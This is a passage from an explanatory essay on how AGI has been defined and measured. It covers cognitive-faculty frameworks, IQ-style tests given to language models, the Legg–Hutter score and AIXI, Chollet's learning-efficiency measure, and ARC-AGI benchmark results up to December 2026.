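Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by not calculating a total. Their framework has ten faculties, which they drew from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text, movements and computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and managing one's own thinking
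- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Speed is not on the list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues do include speed, so moving a model to faster chips could raise its general intelligence score under their system.

Testing has three stages. First, examiners give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should stay private so that developers can't train models on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain that figure is, which matters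 because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

A system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", according to Burnell and colleagues. This rule judges a system by its weakest faculty, as Fourati's mean does at minus infinity. If human scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for mental tests, the share of people above the median on all $n$ faculties is $1/(n+1)$. That is one person in eleven, so the other ten would also have significant cognitive weaknesses under this rule. Burnell and colleagues are right that a machine with a serious gap will fail at things most people can do, but most people manage with several abilities below the median. A lower threshold on every faculty would be closer to what generality means in people.

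Burnell and colleagues illustrated the framework with profiles of three hypothetical systems. They did not score any real systems because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition did not yet exist. In March 2026 they announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to get outsiders to build the missing tests.

### Human tests in a machine

Some of the same researchers tested real models with a different battery in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). They began with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, which they adapted for six models from around 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models did better than about 98% of people on verbal comprehension and working memory. On visual puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the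 10th percentile and the others did worse than 99% of people.

Scores this close to the top and bottom of the scale leave little room to measure progress, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a harder battery of 428 questions. The models had to handle sequences of up to 1,600 items, while people repeat up to nine digits. Across six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, showed a similarly uneven pattern in visual reasoning.

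Two of the results suggest that a human test can measure something different in a machine. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tried to make the vocabulary test harder by using rarer and rarer words, but the models found them all about equally easy. A person who knows a very rare word probably reads a lot and learns words quickly, whereas a model may simply have had the word in its training data. The models also received a set of algebra puzzles about balanced scales, once in words and once as pictures. Their performance soon approached mastery on the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. The mathematics was identical, so a low score on the pictures may only mean that a model has trouble seeing what is on the scales, not that it is bad at reasoning.

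Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from a basic limit in how the models work, but they say a shortage of visual training data could also explain it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against confusing these two explanations by giving their pattern test in both words and pictures, with two points for each.

The memory tests have a similar problem. A person who repeats digits has to hold them in mind, whereas a language model can usually refer back to them in its input, which is more like reading them off a sheet of paper. The score is still useful for predicting whether the model can handle a long list, but it is weaker evidence of the other abilities that go with a good memory in people.

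Reynolds separates two uses of CHC theory that are easy to confuse. The first is to help a tester choose varied tasks, which requires no assumption about how machines work. The second is to treat the scores as measures of the same ten abilities in a machine, which needs separate evidence. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since Ilić and Gignac did not find the CHC structure in the 591 models they studied. Reynolds also cites an experiment by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models with psychological questionnaires made for people. The rankings did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism they went in the opposite direction. Those questionnaires measure attitudes rather than abilities, so the experiment is a reason for caution about the second use more than a direct refutation of it.

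Burnell and colleagues can answer that they measure only performance. They expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and they call their list a starting point. This is a reasonable defence for a description of performance, but it leaves open how far the results extend beyond the tests. As Reynolds points out, high marks in law, coding and mathematics are equally consistent with general ability and with skill at short, familiar-looking questions. Adding an eleventh domain of short questions would not show which explanation is right.

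*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction in assessing the definition. Psychologists fixed the list of domains in advance, so a developer can't pass by picking only the favourable ones, which is an advantage over looser definitions. But the definition only requires a system to cover different domains, not to carry its abilities into new conditions.

### Tools and missing memory

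A system can also work around a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. They describe two. Developers make up for the lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text, such as all the code for a program, into the model's input each time. They make up for unreliable recall by letting the model search for facts before it answers.

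Their rules are meant to prevent this. In the long-term memory tests, the examiner presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, with external tools switched off. Search is also off in the hallucination tests, but it is on for questions about current affairs, because a model can't be expected to know that day's news without it.

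Burnell and colleagues would leave a system's built-in tools on, but they admit that this can spoil a test. If a system looks up the date of a battle, for example, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools. They also doubt that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which comes from the human brain, applies to machines, and they prefer to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time.

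These rules could give very different results for the same model. An agent that writes notes to a file at the end of each session and reads them at the start of the next would probably recall the plot of a story after two days. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes if they were a built-in part of the system, while Hendrycks and colleagues might regard them as another contortion. People with amnesia also use notebooks, which help them keep appointments but don't make them good at learning a new job.

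Whether notes are an adequate substitute is at least partly an empirical question. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the long-input workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. One could test this by giving new employees and agents with notes the same unfamiliar job and comparing how much each group improved after a month.

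## Intelligence as average performance over all possible tasks

The abilities in CHC theory and in Google DeepMind's framework come from studies of people, and a machine might be intelligent in ways that no list of human abilities covers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this problem by counting every task that a computer could set. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of it mathematically. The result, the Legg–Hutter score, is a single number that doesn't depend on how other systems perform. An IQ only compares a person with a population, and a population of machines would change every few months.

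### From a phrase to a formula

In this theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a dog or a program. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and responds with an action. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a reward can convey a task without language, as when a trainer teaches a dog by giving it food at the right moments.

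In one of their examples, the agent wins a dollar for guessing how many of two tossed coins land heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

Adding up rewards raises the question of how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another experiments for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the score depends on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early and late rewards count.

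Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer can simulate. Games of chance qualify, because a computer can work with the probabilities. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, so people already score higher by applying Occam's razor.

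To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost always need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

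- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its score.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is its weight.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. An extremely complex environment can still be easy, because it might give the full reward whatever the agent does.

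Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a program that just keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. This program would play chess very badly, but it would outscore Deep Blue because it would do better than chance in almost every environment. Remembering earlier steps would raise its score further, and so would planning. In one environment, the agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead will mostly stay at the bottom.

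Legg and Hutter could not say where people would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some learning programs might score higher than people.

### The agent with the highest score

AIXI is a theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Hutter devised AIXI first, and the score developed from that work. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, and gives simpler environments higher probability. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly become less probable. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the hypotheses. It will experiment when the information is likely to increase later reward, without a separate instruction to explore.

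No computer can run AIXI, since no program can calculate $K$ in general, and considering every future would also take far too long. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that AIXI cannot consider itself part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and an environment that contained AIXI would not be computable. Researchers have since extended the theory to deal with this.

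An agent with the best average performance can still do worse than others in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with a lot of built-in knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI would. Google's driving software, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI but do worse at anything unrelated to driving. A trained language model has a vast amount of knowledge, whereas AIXI starts with only a preference for simple explanations. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a fair comparison would either give AIXI the model's training data first or compare AIXI with the method for training the model instead of the finished model.

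### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

- specialist: 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.5125
- generalist: 0.5/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.9/16 = 0.50625

The specialist wins despite doing badly in two of the three environments, because A counts eight times as much as C. With equal weights, the generalist would win by 0.73 to 0.43.

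The full score has the same bias towards simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 or less, would carry about 95% of the weight. A genius who was bad at simple things would score poorly. If, as one could argue, an agent with only half marks in the simplest environment deserves to lose because it missed an obvious pattern, then the score mostly measures whether an agent notices obvious patterns, which is a small part of what people mean by general intelligence.

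### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore define $K$ relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On another reference machine, B might have a complexity of 1 and A a complexity of 2. The specialist's total would then be 0.3375 and the generalist's 0.58125, so the generalist would score much higher even though neither agent had changed.

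The usual defence is that any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed-length translation program, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference matters little for an object with a complexity of a million bits, but it matters more here, because ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024 and most of the weight belongs to environments with complexities of only a few bits.

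Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. Take an AIXI built for one reference machine and find out what its first action would be. Now define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a suitably chosen second machine, this environment has 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. (Their version of the score discounts later rewards, so it still can't exceed 1.)

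A similar trick can make almost any behaviour look intelligent. Choose a policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then gives no further reward. If this environment has enough weight, doing nothing gets close to the highest possible score. An AIXI that uses this weighting will also do nothing, as long as that brings some reward, because it judges any experiment too dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

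These machines are contrived, and one could insist on a natural one. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents, which seems plausible, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and proved that his method yields no stable ranking. Another idea is to choose a trusted machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. It might also let in contrived machines, since in their construction an interpreter of about ten bits is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on one that favours a chosen policy with a tolerance of 0.001.

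### No free lunch

Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next one. If all five-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, then 01010 and 01011 are equally likely, and any prediction will be right half the time. The same is true after any other first four digits. A program that looks for patterns therefore does no better, on average over all sequences, than one that always guesses 0.

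The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning in general. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states that all learning algorithms have the same expected error, averaged uniformly over every possible environment. So an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do correspondingly badly on others. Some people take this to mean that general intelligence is impossible.

The theorems don't apply to the Legg–Hutter score, because its weights are unequal. It gives simple environments more weight, so agents that find simple patterns score higher. But the theorems do show that without this preference for simplicity, good and bad learners would score the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of measuring performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates these weights.

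Legg and Hutter concede that Occam's razor sometimes fails. For example, a man might lay out $10 notes and ask "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note whenever you say yes, so you say yes to the thirteenth, and he shoots you. A less intelligent person who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Yes was still the intelligent answer, and Legg and Hutter want weights that reward such answers on average. This is a good argument for preferring simple hypotheses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, but a weaker one for testing agents mainly in simple environments. An office or a hospital ward would take a very long program to describe, so it has almost no weight in the score, even though people want to know how AI systems perform in such places.

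### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar concludes more broadly that it makes no sense to call a system AGI without saying which tasks it will face, how often each will come up, how to judge success and what resources the system may use. His own definition has nine conditions relative to those choices, including breadth, learning a new task quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills and coping with small changes.

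He then proves that a system can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof is less impressive than the conclusion, because each distribution puts all the probability on a single task, first one that the system does well and then one that it does badly. That is a strange setting for a claim about breadth. According to Majumdar, another theorem shows that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. But the change in his proof has to be larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks, the proof shifts more than 5% of the probability onto a task it fails. A much smaller shift could disqualify a system that was only just passing, but not one that rarely failed.

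Majumdar also proves that no program can decide correctly, for every possible agent, whether that agent is AGI. Most interesting questions about what programs do have the same limit, but examiners can still sample tasks and estimate a failure rate.

His basic point is still right, and it applies to people too, since human abilities suit the tasks in human lives. The weights in the Legg–Hutter score supply the explicit distribution he demanded, but the score sets no limit on resources. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out such a limit. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Their formula does reward learning quickly from experience, and the AI researcher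 François Chollet later defined intelligence as that kind of efficiency.

### From a definition to a test

No one can calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly. Besides the problem with $K$, there are infinitely many environments, and an agent may have to spend forever in each. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. They can't check for every regularity, so in practice they check for many. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. An examiner could similarly estimate intelligence by testing an agent in randomly generated environments and weighting the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical test of this kind.

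Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already proposed another, the anytime intelligence test. They wanted a test that would suit any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. The examiner should be able to stop it at any time and still get a rough score, which would improve the longer the test ran. To make this feasible, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which a computer can calculate:

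$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,l(p) + \log \text{time}(p, x)\,\}$$

Here $p$ is any program that produces $x$, $l(p)$ is its length in bits, and time is the number of steps $p$ takes. A short program no longer counts as simple if it runs for a very long time.

They also excluded environments that are useless for testing, such as those that stop responding or where nothing the agent does makes any difference. Rewards in the remaining environments must balance, so that results from different environments can be combined fairly. The test adapts to the agent's level, so it doesn't spend most of its time on environments that are far too easy or far too hard.

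Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. This version did not adapt to the agent or take speed into account. It had seven environments of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in a repeating pattern and left positive or negative rewards. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which character was which and where each would go next. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest.

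An agent moving at random would average 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both tended to do worse when the characters' pattern was more complex.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and kept the best. The people had no such preparation, although they could carry experience from one environment to the next. Q-learning was therefore something like the specialist in the example above, with settings chosen for this kind of environment. The sample was also small.

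But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the main fault was the choice of environments. Weighting by simplicity produces many small environments with simple patterns, which leave no room for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with other people. They recommended giving more weight to environments that allow these things. A measure that can't distinguish a university lecturer from a table of numbers is not much use for deciding whether a machine has reached human-level general intelligence, even if people are not especially intelligent by a universal standard, as Legg and Hutter half suspected. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues continued to look for a test that would suit any system, including a group, in a follow-up paper, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012).

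### The scale from AGI to superintelligence

At Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, still use the Legg–Hutter score to describe machine intelligence as a continuous scale, though not to test anything. On this scale, AGI is the point at which a system roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much further along, and AIXI is at the end.

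They set the threshold for superintelligence by comparison with organisations. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited technology, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem for them.

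Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score "is not literal", and they accept most of the objections to it. They grant that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in the real world. One remedy they suggest is restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so they also suggest just giving such tasks more weight. Either way, someone would have to decide which tasks interest people, and Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid that kind of choice.

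The definitions of AGI and superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* do not depend on the score, because both compare machines with people. The theory gives a reason to think that human intelligence is not a natural limit, since AIXI would learn from less data than any person. It does not show where people fall on the scale, or how much higher a real computer could score.

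## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. He judges intelligence by how little of either a system needs to learn something new. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, were prepared to call a giant table of ready-made answers intelligent if it performed well enough.

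### Buying skill

An engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ puzzle can write the solution as a program. The program will do well on that kind of puzzle, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Training data can also produce skill without intelligence. For example, a program could record every situation it meets in a video game along with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one on record. With enough recordings, it could master any video game by lookup alone.

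One of Chollet's real examples is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. It could also use only 16 of the game's 100-odd characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

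In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, which did not learn chess as a person does. Chollet gives a similar answer to the complaint that people redefine intelligence each time a machine succeeds. He thinks people who make it confuse the chess program with the intelligence of those who built it.

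So Chollet asks how a system copes with situations that neither it nor its developers foresaw. He describes degrees of this ability. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs can usually do so in new photographs, which is the easiest kind of generalisation. Making coffee in any stranger's kitchen takes much more flexibility. The highest degree is handling entirely new tasks that resemble old ones only abstractly, and in 2019 Chollet thought only people, and possibly some other animals, could do it.

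### The measure

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, only a learner can be intelligent, not the "skill programs" it produces. For example, a method for training game-playing networks is a learner, and a network it has trained to play one game is a skill program.

The formula again uses Kolmogorov complexity. For a given task, $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program $S$ that performs well enough, and $K(S \mid L)$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ if it has $L$ to work from. The measure has four parts:

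- Scope is the set of tasks that count. Each has a value, $\omega$, and a required level of skill, $\theta$.
- Priors, $P$, are the share of the solution that the learner's starting state, $L_0$, already provides: $P = 1 - K(S \mid L_0)/K(S)$.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant information in each step of practice that is new to the learner, added up over all the steps and divided by $K(S)$.
- Generalisation difficulty, $D$, is the share of the solution still missing when one has both $L_0$ and $T$, the shortest program that does perfectly in practice: $D = K(S \mid T, L_0)/K(S)$.

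Together they give

$$I = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\omega\,\theta \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{D}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $C$ is a course of practice that brings the learner to the required skill, and $p_C$ is its probability. A learner that succeeds only some of the time therefore scores lower.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar part. In one of Chollet's examples, a program is given two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this fails when the program is tested on −0.1, for which the correct label is "true". A program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. That program is longer, but Chollet regards the extra length as necessary for handling unexpected cases. The Legg–Hutter score, by contrast, favours agents that find the simplest pattern.

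Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.1. Ten lessons contain the other 900 bits, 90 in each. $D$ is 0.3.

The fast learner absorbs each lesson at once. Its experience is 900 bits, so $E$ is 0.9 and it scores 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.3. The slow learner absorbs 9 bits at a time and has to hear each lesson ten times. The first hearing contains 90 new bits, the second 81, and so on down to 9, which makes 495 bits per lesson and 4,950 in total. Its $E$ is 4.95, and it scores 0.3 / 5.05, or about 0.06. It needs ten times as many hearings, but its score is still about a fifth of the fast learner's, because each repetition contains less that is new to it. If the fast learner heard the repetitions too, its score would stay the same, since they would contain nothing new to it.

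A third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits and learns the rest in one lesson. Its $P + E$ is also 1, but $D$ can never exceed $1 - P$, so the system scores at most 0.1. Building in most of the answer lowers the score even though the system needs hardly any practice.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that have similar prior knowledge and reach the same level of skill, and seeing which needed less practice. He also rejects a universal scale, because human minds, like human bodies, are adaptable but specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet would therefore measure general AI on the tasks people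 can learn.

### Adaptation under scarcity

Pei Wang also puts learning at the centre of intelligence, which he defines in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He wanted a definition that was simple, stayed close to ordinary usage, drew a sharp boundary and led to fruitful research. A doctor in an emergency department lacks both knowledge and resources, because no textbook covers the exact patient and there isn't time to run every test. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, adds that people's solutions to the same problem change as they gain experience. For example, the doctor may treat the same symptoms differently after a bad outcome.

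This excludes AIXI, the agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, because AIXI has unlimited computing power. Chollet's formula doesn't exclude such a system, because it counts only information. A learner that needed one example and a thousand years of calculation would score very well. Chollet mentions computing, time and energy as things one could add to the formula.

Wang's definition specifies what kind of system is intelligent but provides no scale for how intelligent it is, so it can't be used to tell when a machine has reached the human level. Even Q-learning, the simple program that matched university staff and students on the anytime intelligence test, meets the definition, because it adapts to its environment with limited knowledge and computing power. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would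 also fit the way people talk about animals and human experts. In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Xu (2024) seeks agreement on a similar definition, adaptation to open environments with limited resources, and leaves the principles by which a system adapts open to debate.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet published a benchmark with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This is a simplified version of one task, with R for a red square and B for a blue one:

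```
Example 1     . . . . .        . . . . .
              R . . . B   →    . . . R B

Example 2     . R .            . . .
              . . .       →    . . .
              . . .            . R .
              . B .            . B .

Test          . . . . . .
              B . . . R .  →   ?
```

The red square moves towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer has R immediately to the right of B. Example 1 alone would also fit the rule "move red three squares to the right", but example 2 rules that out.

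Solving the tasks requires no language or schooling, only knowledge that Chollet considers roughly innate in people, such as that objects hold together, that agents have goals, how to count to about ten, and simple geometry. Every task has its own rule, so practice should help less than it does in chess. Developers never see the 200 tasks in the private set.

ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, offers prizes for solving it. According to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. They were probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on a public test set.

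During the 2024 competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of up to ten who tried each one. The human score of 100% that people often quote means that every task met this standard, not that a typical person would solve them all. If ten people each had a 50% chance of solving each task, about 99% of the tasks would have at least two solvers, but the average score would be 50%.

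No system got above 5% in early 2025. ARC Prize (2025) called that year the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after systems that propose a solution, check it and revise it. The competition winner used this method to reach 24%, at 20 cents a task. By December, IntuitionLabs listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2%, against 17.6% for GPT-5.1. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target in that year's competition, which Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

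Competitors had to run their systems offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several of its agents separately write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another agent inspects their work and revises the answers. Chollet had expected a solution to involve writing programs, but he had in mind a special programming language with the innate human concepts built in, not a general language model.

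### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to work out everything else by experiment. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level, so the comparison is with a typical successful player.

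The best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

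The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better in September, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the fact that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The amount of reasoning mattered much less with the adapter. Across six settings, from no reasoning to the maximum, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

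With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It tracked the games in a shorthand it invented, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for the next changes to two coloured mechanisms. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people, even when they succeeded.

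Faisal reports newer results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best entry in the offline competition scored 72.56%. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

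ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that solving the benchmark would not prove that a system had this ability, and it repeated the point after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Jobs and friendships are seldom like this. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to expose the remaining gap between AI and people, but a system that succeeds at one may still fail at other things ordinary people can do.

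The action count also falls short of Chollet's own theory, because it measures experience within a game, $E$, but not what the player knew beforehand, $P$. He wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and language models have been trained on much of the internet. The 500 human players also had a lifetime of experience, which for some surely included video games. Astra's result is strong evidence that it needs little practice with games of this kind, but does not show how efficiently Astra turned its training data into that ability.

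Small networks trained from scratch come closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another such network, with 76 million parameters, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These networks may be more efficient learners than Astra, but they haven't reached the same level of skill, so the comparison isn't valid under Chollet's rules.

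Chollet also admitted that nobody had established whether scores on his puzzles predict performance at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that a definition tied this closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Low scores may also mislead, since GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a famous conjecture but made almost no progress in the games until OpenAI changed two settings.

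### Knowing everything but learning slowly

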